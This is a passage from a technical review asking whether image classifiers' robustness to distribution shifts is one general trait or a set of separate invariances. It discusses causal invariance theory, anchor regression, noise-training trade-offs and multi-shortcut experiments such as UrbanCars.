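The ordinary predictor, which uses dose and result without correction, has an error of 0.33 at the training hospital, 0.67 at a hospital where the dose does not follow severity (s = 0), and 1.22 where the dose follows severity five times as strongly. Precise removal loses much less accuracy than dropping inputs, but it requires more knowledge. Subtracting the dose's effect requires knowing how much each unit raises the result. At the two upper levels, the training data may not determine the needed quantities at all, and counterfactuals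 also require assumptions about the form of the equations.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a model loses when it is limited to stable variables, using 17,379 hourly records of real bicycle rentals. They trained models on one season and tested them on the other three. On held-out data from the training season, a model that used all the weather variables had a median squared error of 37, compared with 41 for a model that used only humidity and wind speed, which a search had found to be stable. In the other seasons, the full model still had the lower average error, 51 against 58. But its errors varied over a range of 105, compared with 35 for the stable model, which did better in the worst season. This comparison slightly favors the stable model, since the search for stable variables used held-out data from all four seasons.

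Their criterion supports the separate-invariances explanation quite directly, because it defines stability only with respect to particular arrows, and closing a path through one arrow does not close a path through another.

### The worst case over all shifts

The argument for unity starts from the question of which predictor is best if almost anything can change. In the infection example, suppose the prediction is w1 × X1 + w2 × X2 + w3 × X3, and any of the three inputs can shift by any amount. A fault of size a in X2 moves the prediction by w2 × a, so the error is unbounded unless w2 is zero, and the same holds for w3. A rise of size a in exposure moves Y by a and the prediction by w1 × a, so w1 must be 1. The only predictor with bounded error therefore uses just the direct cause, X1.

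According to Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, Nicolai Meinshausen established this result in general for linear relations. If interventions of any strength can act directly on every variable except the target, the unique predictor with the smallest worst-case squared error is the one that applies the target's own mechanism to its direct causes. Bing and colleagues extended this to nonlinear relations with additive noise. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, requires that the shift neither act directly on the target nor change the mechanism that connects the inputs to the target. The more dangerous germ violates these conditions, and the causal predictor did worst in that case.

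So one property, predicting from direct causes, gives stability under a whole class of shifts. If models differed mainly in how close they came to having it, robustness to all of those shifts would rise and fall together, as the common-factor explanation predicts. But in the example, a model uses X1 alone exactly when it is stable under both A and B. A model can be stable under only one of them, so two imperfect models can have opposite strengths. The theorem identifies the best predictor and gives no reason to expect that imperfect ones will improve on all shifts at the same rate.

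Finding the direct causes is also hard. Invariant causal prediction, the method Bühlmann describes, tests every subset of inputs for a stable relation to the target across the training environments, then keeps only the inputs found in all the subsets that pass. With a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, all the inputs it keeps are true causes, but it may keep very few. In data on 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 measurements of normal yeast and 1,479 of yeast with one gene deleted, it found eight significant relations, and held-out experiments showed that six were strong effects.

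Real shifts are also rarely unlimited. For smaller sets of shifts, Bühlmann describes a method called anchor regression, which uses a recorded variable such as the hospital or the year as an "anchor". It splits the prediction error into a part that the anchor explains and a part that it does not, and minimizes

error unexplained by the anchor + γ × error explained by the anchor

Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary regression. Larger values minimize the worst-case error over shifts in the directions that the anchor produced in training, and γ sets how large those shifts can be. Bühlmann calls the inputs that still have weight when γ becomes very large "diluted causal". These inputs relate stably to the target under the kinds of shift seen in training, even when the true causes cannot be identified from the data.

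To apply this to the infection example, suppose the training hospitals differ only in how their X2 machines are calibrated, with a variance of 1 between hospitals. The table gives the resulting errors for the same faults of size 2.

| γ | Weights on X1, X2 and X3 | No shift | Shift A | Shift B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.45, 0.09, 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 1.25 |
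| Very large | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

A γ of 4 protects against faults of up to size 2 in X2, and at that size it has the lowest error of the three. But each increase in γ makes the predictor worse under shift B, because some of the weight removed from X2 goes to X3, and no training hospital had a faulty machine for X3. X1 and X3 are the diluted causal inputs here, although X3 is an effect of the disease. The choice of γ therefore controls robustness to every shift of the kind seen in training, but robustness to another kind can change in the opposite direction.

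Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, studied test shifts that include directions that never varied in training. The training data are then consistent with several worst cases, and they proved for a linear model that existing robustness methods are not optimal in this setting. On gene-expression data, a method that accounted for this uncertainty did better than existing methods, and its advantage grew with the share of test data from unseen environments.

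Bing and colleagues study networks that receive only a scrambled version of the causes, as an image classifier receives pixels instead of objects and lighting. In this setting, solving the worst-case problem determines the overall function from input to prediction, but many different internal variables give the same function. A network could thus be robust to every shift in the class without representing each cause separately.

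### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, give the strongest theoretical result in favor of robustness being one general trait. They define an agent as anything that uses observations to choose a decision that maximizes a score, which includes classifiers. An agent's regret is how far its expected score falls below the best achievable. They proved that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. The model's error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small, and the model becomes exact as regret goes to zero. An approximate causal model is also enough to find low-regret decisions, so having such a model and adapting well to these shifts are nearly equivalent.

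The proof reconstructs the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent scores a point for correctly guessing whether a machine will fail, and we want to know the chance p of failure in a hot room. We tell the agent that with probability q someone has heated the room, and otherwise someone has made the machine unable to fail. The chance of failure is q × p, so an ideal agent changes its guess from "works" to "fails" when q × p passes one half. If it changes at q = 0.625, p is 0.8. If p is below one half, the same method works with a machine that is certain to fail. Repeating this for a cold room shows whether heat affects failure. An agent that changed its guess late, at q = 0.65, would lead us to estimate p at 0.77, and the delay would lower its expected score by at most 0.04 points.

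The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment before the score is determined. This excludes most robots and game players, although Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to them.
- The best decision depends on the environment. Otherwise, an agent could do well by always making the same choice.
- The shifts include every local intervention on every relevant variable, and every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule, for instance by setting it to a constant or adding 2.
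- The result holds for almost all problems but not for a few finely balanced ones, such as those in which a variable affects how uncertain the score is without affecting its average.

The agent also knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this strengthens the result, because adapting to an unannounced shift is harder and must require at least as much knowledge.

The theorem therefore implies little about a model that passes a handful of tests. Image classifiers are tested on perhaps a dozen shifted test sets, which cover far less than all mixtures of all interventions. A predictor that uses X1 and X3 passes every test that involves a fault in X2, however large the fault, without containing any information about how X2 works. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts still requires knowing part of the causal model, but they do not prove how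 much.

Low regret is also a more demanding standard than stability. With both machines faulty, the predictor that uses X1 alone keeps its error at 1. An agent that knew about the faults could subtract 2 from each faulty reading, average all three inputs and have an error of 0.33. It would need to know how both machines work, and learning about one would not teach it about the other. A complete causal model brings robustness to all of these shifts, but it consists of separate mechanisms that an agent could learn one at a time. Two agents with incomplete models could have the same total knowledge and be robust to different shifts. The theorem would support the common-factor explanation only if training usually improved all parts of the model together, and it does not cover how models learn.

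### Causal knowledge with limited data

The results so far mostly concern what someone could do with unlimited data. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) studied how much causal knowledge helps when there is plenty of training data but only a few labeled examples from the place where the model will be used. They used linear regression with a list of candidate predictors, each using a different subset of the inputs. Partial causal knowledge shortens the list by excluding subsets that cannot be stable.

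The number of labeled examples needed from the new place depends on the margin, the difference in error on the new data between the best candidate and the others. With two candidates and unlimited training data, roughly 1/margin examples are enough to benefit from the better one, and with far fewer, no method can reliably do so. These figures leave out constant factors and a minimum number of examples that grows with the number of inputs. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples can require about 1/margin² of them. The more efficient procedure first discards candidates that disagree strongly with a model trained only on the new examples, then repeatedly combines the remaining ones and rejects those too far from the combination. Apart from constant factors, its guarantee is never worse than the one for training on the new examples alone.

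In the infection example, the margin depends on the size of the shift. If only X2 can be faulty, the two sensible candidates are a predictor that uses all three inputs, with an error of 1/3 + t²/9 for a fault of size t, and one that uses only X1 and X3, with an error of 1/2. Kostin and colleagues get the same two formulas from a similar example with four inputs. As the fault shrinks from 2 to 1.3, the margin between the two errors falls from 0.28 to 0.02, and 1/margin rises from about 4 to about 47. Causal knowledge is easiest to use when shifts are large, because a few examples are then enough to reveal the unstable predictor's errors.

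Their example also shows that partial causal knowledge can mislead. The target has two direct causes, but the training domains differ only in the first. Invariant causal prediction then returns only the first cause, and a predictor built on it can have unlimited error if the second cause shifts. Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why invariance methods often lose to ordinary training on realistic benchmarks. The training domains usually do not vary enough to reveal the stable inputs, and even when they do, the stable inputs may predict poorly on the particular data a model is applied to. A list of candidates and a few labeled examples avoid both problems when the margin is large. When it is small, the examples may not reveal the better candidate, but choosing the wrong one would add little error, only 0.02 with the fault of 1.3.

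## Training changes that show which shifts move together

A factor analysis compares models that differ in many ways at once, so it can't show why their scores rise and fall together. Training experiments can give better evidence because researchers train two networks that differ in only one way, such as whether the training pictures contain added noise, and compare their scores on many shifts. Laugros and colleagues used experiments of this kind to compute their overlapping score.

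A training change that acts on a common factor should change the score on each shift in proportion to that score's loading on the factor. The ratio between the changes on any two shifts should then be the same for every such training change. If all the loadings are positive, no such change can raise one score and lower another, except by chance. If the invariances are separate, some scores may stay the same, and others may fall if the network loses an invariance it had.

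Classifiers that do better on ordinary test images usually do better on shifted images too, so a gain on every shift is only interesting if it is larger than we would expect from the gain on ordinary images.

### Noise training and image frequency

Adding noise to training pictures makes classifiers better on noisy pictures and worse on foggy ones. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) proposes an explanation based on image frequency. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns. Broad stripes, or low frequencies, carry gradual changes such as a sky that darkens toward the top, and narrow stripes, or high frequencies, carry fine detail such as fur. Photographs are strongest in the low frequencies. Random noise changes every pixel independently, so high frequencies make up much more of it than of a photograph. Fog and reduced contrast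 mainly change the low frequencies.

The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 with added random noise or adversarial examples, then tested them on 15 corruptions at five severities. They also tested AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image changes tuned for accuracy on clean pictures. They removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test includes both. The table gives accuracy in percent.

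| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Noise added | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

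Noise training raised accuracy by about 25 points on shot noise but lowered it by 18 on fog and 25 on contrast. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than 3 points, so a general decline cannot explain the losses on fog and contrast. The pattern was similar on ImageNet, where noise training raised accuracy on noisy pictures from 44.9 to 69.6 percent and lowered it on foggy ones from 57.2 to 47.4 percent. The results for adversarial training are less clear. Accuracy fell by 17 points on fog, 5 on contrast and 9 on clean pictures, so only the loss on fog clearly exceeds the general decline.

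Yin and colleagues tested the frequency explanation more directly by training a network with a filter that removed fine detail from its input images. The network's accuracy rose from 67.7 to 74.5 percent on shot noise and fell from 90.0 to 81.9 percent on fog. This suggests that noise training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast disturb.

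Frequency doesn't explain everything, however. Yin and colleagues made an artificial noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog and added it to the training pictures. This lowered accuracy on real fog at every severity, and at the worst it fell from 74.3 to 46.3 percent. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, which matter less in photographs, but not low ones. The result also means that two changes with the same mix of frequencies can test different invariances.

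AutoAugment raised accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, which looks more like the effect of a common factor. But if a common factor alone explained these changes, they would be proportional to the changes from noise training. Across the 15 corruptions, the two sets of changes correlate at only 0.40, compared with 0.88 for noise training and adversarial training. Even the 0.40 may overstate the similarity, because both methods have the most room to improve where ordinary training does worst.

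In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained on all the corruptions except one and tested on the one left out. Performance was better than with ordinary training on 12 of the 13 corruptions they could test this way. The gain was 26 points on shot noise but less than 1 on fog. Shot noise closely resembles some of the other corruptions, so the network could learn the relevant invariance from them.

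### Sixteen ways a picture can be unusual

Corruptions are artificial, but ordinary photographs also vary in many ways. For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had annotators compare each of the 50,000 ImageNet test pictures with three typical pictures of its class. The annotators marked how it differed on 16 factors, including pose, background, lighting and texture. The researchers then kept the most important factor for each picture.

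In a controlled experiment, researchers trained a ResNet-50 many times with the same optimizer, number of epochs and data order. They varied only the random seed and the strength of one augmentation at a time (a change made to training pictures). Each augmentation had side effects.

| Augmentation | More robust to | Less robust to |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops | Pose, partial views, pattern | Unusual breeds or types within a class, small objects |
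| Color changes | Color, brightness, large objects | Pose |
| Blur | Texture, unusual breeds or types | Pose |

A network that sees crops learns to cope with partly visible objects, as we would expect, but there is no obvious reason why color changes should make it worse at unusual poses. Part of the answer may lie in the score. For each factor, the researchers computed

error ratio = error rate on pictures with that factor / error rate on all pictures

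Suppose half of the pictures are unusual in color and half in pose, and a network gets 25 percent of the color pictures and 20 percent of the pose pictures wrong. Its overall error rate is 22.5 percent, so its ratio for pose is 20 / 22.5, or 0.89. If color training cuts the error rate on the color pictures to 20 percent and leaves the pose error rate unchanged, the ratio for pose rises to 1.00. The network then looks less robust to pose, although it makes the same number of mistakes on the pose pictures.

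So the table is good evidence that augmentations help with some factors more than others, but weak evidence that they do absolute harm. The sample sizes also differ greatly, with pose the most important factor in 15,031 pictures and brighter lighting in only 45.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also found a pattern that favors a general trait. Among 209 existing models, overall accuracy predicted accuracy on each factor well, and most models struggled with the same factors. However, the researchers note that the factors divide up an in-distribution test set, so a model that gets every picture right must also have perfect accuracy on every factor.

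### Several shortcuts in one training set

A shortcut is a cue that a model uses because it is spuriously correlated with the label, such as foliage in pictures of insects. Most experiments on shortcuts include only one. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each picture shows a car on a background with another object beside it, and the classifier must say whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In training, the background matches the car type in 95 percent of pictures (an alley for a sedan, a forest road for a truck). The object also matches in 95 percent (a fire hydrant for a sedan, a cow for a truck). The two cues are independent given the car type, so both match in 90.25 percent of pictures and neither does in 0.25 percent.

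The table shows how far accuracy falls below in-distribution accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both cues point the wrong way. GroupDRO gives more weight to the groups of training pictures on which the network does worst, and needs labels for the cues. JTT doesn't need these labels in training. It trains one network briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the pictures the first got wrong.

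| Training method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| GroupDRO with background labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO with object labels | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| GroupDRO with both labels | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| JTT, first network trained for one epoch | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, first network trained for two epochs | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
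| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

GroupDRO trained with background labels nearly removed the background gap but more than doubled the object gap, and training it with object labels did the reverse. In-distribution accuracy was 96.0 percent with background labels and 95.7 percent with object labels, compared with 97.6 percent for ordinary training, so a loss of general accuracy does not explain the wider gaps.

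The two JTT rows show that training the first network for one extra epoch reverses the result. After one epoch, an ordinary network relies mainly on the background, and its answers match the background in 82.6 percent of balanced pictures. After two epochs, its answers match the background and the object about equally often, at roughly 71 percent each. JTT therefore corrects mostly for whichever cue the first network had learned, which suggests that networks learn the two cues separately and at different speeds.

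Li and colleagues reported a similar problem on ImageNet, but the evidence there is weaker because training against one shortcut mostly left the others unchanged. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks use it to recognize cartons. Pasting a similar watermark on every test picture cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 percent. Retraining the last layer on watermarked pictures reduced the watermark gap from 25.4 to 5.8 points, while the background gap went from 5.2 to 5.3. Training against texture reduced the texture gap from 69.4 to 64.0, while the watermark gap went from 25.4 to 25.9. These small increases are better described as no change, although Li and colleagues count them as amplified shortcuts. Their separate measure for cartons rose by 6 points, but that is only 3 pictures, since ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class.

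Pretraining produced larger changes. A network pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, with only its last layer retrained, had a gap of 19.8 points on renditions, compared with 50.4 for an ordinary network of the same design. But its background gap was larger, at 10.4 points compared with 5.4.

The researchers' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, performed best on UrbanCars. It trains a separate last layer for each type of image alteration, then uses another classifier to predict which alteration a test image has and weight the layers accordingly. On ImageNet, a single last layer trained on all the alterations did about as well as the ensemble against watermarks, worse against backgrounds and repainted textures, and slightly better on renditions. It appears difficult for one set of weights to accommodate every invariance at once.

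How shortcuts interact is still unclear. *MiMu* (2025), a paper on a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers, suggests that a weak shortcut may make a model rely less on a strong one. With both present, the model's performance would then fall between its levels with each shortcut alone.

### When training edits cover only some shortcuts

Li and colleagues interpret a wider gap as greater reliance on the remaining shortcut. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a different explanation. Suppose researchers edit the training pictures so that a cue, such as the background, no longer predicts the label. Alavi calls such a cue covered. In a simple linear model, each cue that still predicts the label has a vote with strength

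s = ln(ρ / (1 − ρ))

where ρ is how often the cue agrees with the label in training. The classifier adds the votes for the correct label, subtracts the votes against it and is right if the result is positive. Covered cues have no vote.

In one version of UrbanCars, the car's shape agrees with the label 90 percent of the time, and the background and object each agree with it 95 percent of the time. The car then has a vote of 2.20, and each shortcut has a vote of 2.94. The table gives the total vote for each group of pictures, assuming the car's shape points to the correct label.

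| Pictures | Nothing covered | Object covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree with the car | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Background misleads | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Object misleads | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Both mislead | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

Covering the object makes the classifier get the second group wrong, when it previously got it right. The classifier gives the background the same weight as before, but the object no longer cancels the misleading background. The worst total rises from −3.69 to −0.75. Alavi proved that in this model, covering more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group, although it can lower accuracy on others. GroupDRO's results in the UrbanCars experiment fit this pattern, since the gap with both cues misleading shrank in both of the runs in which one of the other gaps grew.

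A network can gain one invariance, lose none and still do worse on a distribution shift, so a lower score on one shift does not necessarily mean that two invariances compete inside the network.

Alavi also tested the rule on neural networks. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a color tint, a border and a faint grating. Alavi trained it with every combination of shortcuts covered, using five seeds, and measured accuracy on every combination of misleading cues. Of the statistically significant changes in accuracy, 97.6 percent went in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average when a newly covered cue had been helping against a misleading one that was still uncovered. Under the rule, accuracy should not have changed for groups whose misleading cues were all covered, but it fell by 8.5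 points.

In a test with eight artificial shortcuts, covering four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. Accuracy fell significantly on 11 of the 15 groups of such pictures and rose on none. A general ability to ignore irrelevant cues would have raised accuracy, unless the loss of helpful cues outweighed the benefit.

The effect was smaller on photographs of birds with two shortcuts, background and watermark. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Covering the watermark lowered it from 91.9 to 86.2 percent where only the background was misleading. Covering both raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5 to 98.2 percent.

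The theory covers only linear classifiers, and most of these shortcuts are artificial. Alavi, the only author, discloses that AI tools helped develop the theory, draft the proofs, and design and run the experiments. A separate AI review checked the proofs. Independent replication would increase confidence in the results.

### One hundred thousand models

The largest body of evidence for generality comes from *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. The researchers trained more than 100,000 models to compare 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test datasets. They built 165 of the pairs by selecting images from datasets with labeled attributes, such as color and size. In some training sets an attribute was correlated with the label, in others some of its values were rare, in others some were missing, and some training sets combined these shifts. The test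 sets for these pairs contained all attribute values equally often.

They concluded that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with others, even if it was designed for only one. Their evidence is a chart of each method's change in accuracy relative to a plain ResNet-18, averaged over datasets and seeds. The paper does not report the correlation between gains on different shifts, so the strength of this tendency is unclear.

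It also doesn't adjust for in-distribution accuracy. All the augmentation methods beat the plain network even in the condition with no shift, where training and test pictures had the same mix of attributes, so at least part of their consistency comes from better learning in general. The training sets were tiny, with about 1,100 pictures or fewer in most conditions and 65 for one dataset with a spurious correlation. When data is that scarce, any method that learns more from each picture is likely to help on every test.

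The remaining three pairs come from real-world collections of wildlife photographs from new cameras, satellite pictures from later years and tissue slides from new hospitals. The researchers published accuracies for 20 methods on these collections, which allows a rough check. For networks trained from scratch, the accuracies correlate as follows.

| Pair of collections | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
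|---|---|---|
| Wildlife and satellite | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Wildlife and tissue | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Satellite and tissue | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The methods that did well on wildlife pictures usually did well on satellite pictures too, but we can infer little from this about how they do on tissue slides. The correlation also depends heavily on three methods that did very badly on both kinds of pictures. Without them, it falls from 0.85 to 0.48 for networks trained from scratch. Wildlife and satellite pictures share two types of shift, new settings and uneven numbers of examples, so overlapping invariances could produce the correlation without a general robustness trait. The correlation also compares raw accuracies on different tasks, so some of it may just reflect which methods train well.

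Augmentation methods were the most successful group on the constructed shifts, but they did not help networks trained from scratch on the three real collections. They averaged 51.2 percent there, compared with 53.9 for the plain ResNet-18. They did help with pretraining, scoring 68.3 percent compared with 61.6.

### A general factor with specific ones

Noise training raised accuracy on noise and lowered it on fog, while AutoAugment raised both. A single factor with fixed loadings cannot explain both results. Positive loadings on every shift are inconsistent with the loss on fog from noise training, and a negative loading on fog alone is inconsistent with the gains from AutoAugment.

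The losses are compatible with a mixed explanation, however, in which a training change affects a general factor and several specific invariances:

Δr(s) = λ(s) × ΔF + w(s, 1) × Δv(1) + … + w(s, K) × Δv(K)

Here Δr(s) is the change in the score on shift s, ΔF is the change in the general factor and Δv(k) is the change in invariance k. Noise training changed accuracy by about +25 points on shot noise and −18 on fog. These changes could combine a general gain of 5 points with specific effects of +20 and −23, but a general gain of 0 or 10 points would fit equally well with different specific effects. We cannot determine the size of the general part from a single training change, and we can determine it from many changes only if they affect different invariances.

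Alavi's rule suggests that the general part might be the strength of the vote from the car itself, which counts toward the total for every group of pictures, whichever cues mislead. If the car's shape agreed with the label 99.9 percent of the time, its vote would be 6.91, more than the 5.89 of both shortcuts together, and the classifier would be right on every group when nothing is covered. It would still use both shortcuts, the background and the accompanying object, so it would be robust without being invariant. Changes of pretraining data may work partly in this way, by giving networks better features for recognizing the object being classified. But strengthening that object's vote also raises in-distribution accuracy, so regressing accuracy out of the robustness scores would remove much of the general factor.

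The studies that found broad gains mostly used broad training changes. AutoAugment mixes many kinds of alteration, and so do several of the augmentation methods in the 168-pair study. A change that improves many separate invariances at once can make them look like one trait, as in the example with six invariances. Broad gains are therefore weaker evidence about the number of traits than the effects of narrow changes, such as noise training or covering one shortcut, and those effects were usually uneven. Large comparisons of training methods have likewise found no method that is best on every shift.

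The 168-pair study already has the data for a stricter analysis. For each method, one could subtract its gain without shift from its gain under each shift, then correlate the remainders across shifts. If methods with larger remainders under spurious correlations also had larger remainders under missing attribute values, that would be evidence for general robustness beyond better learning.
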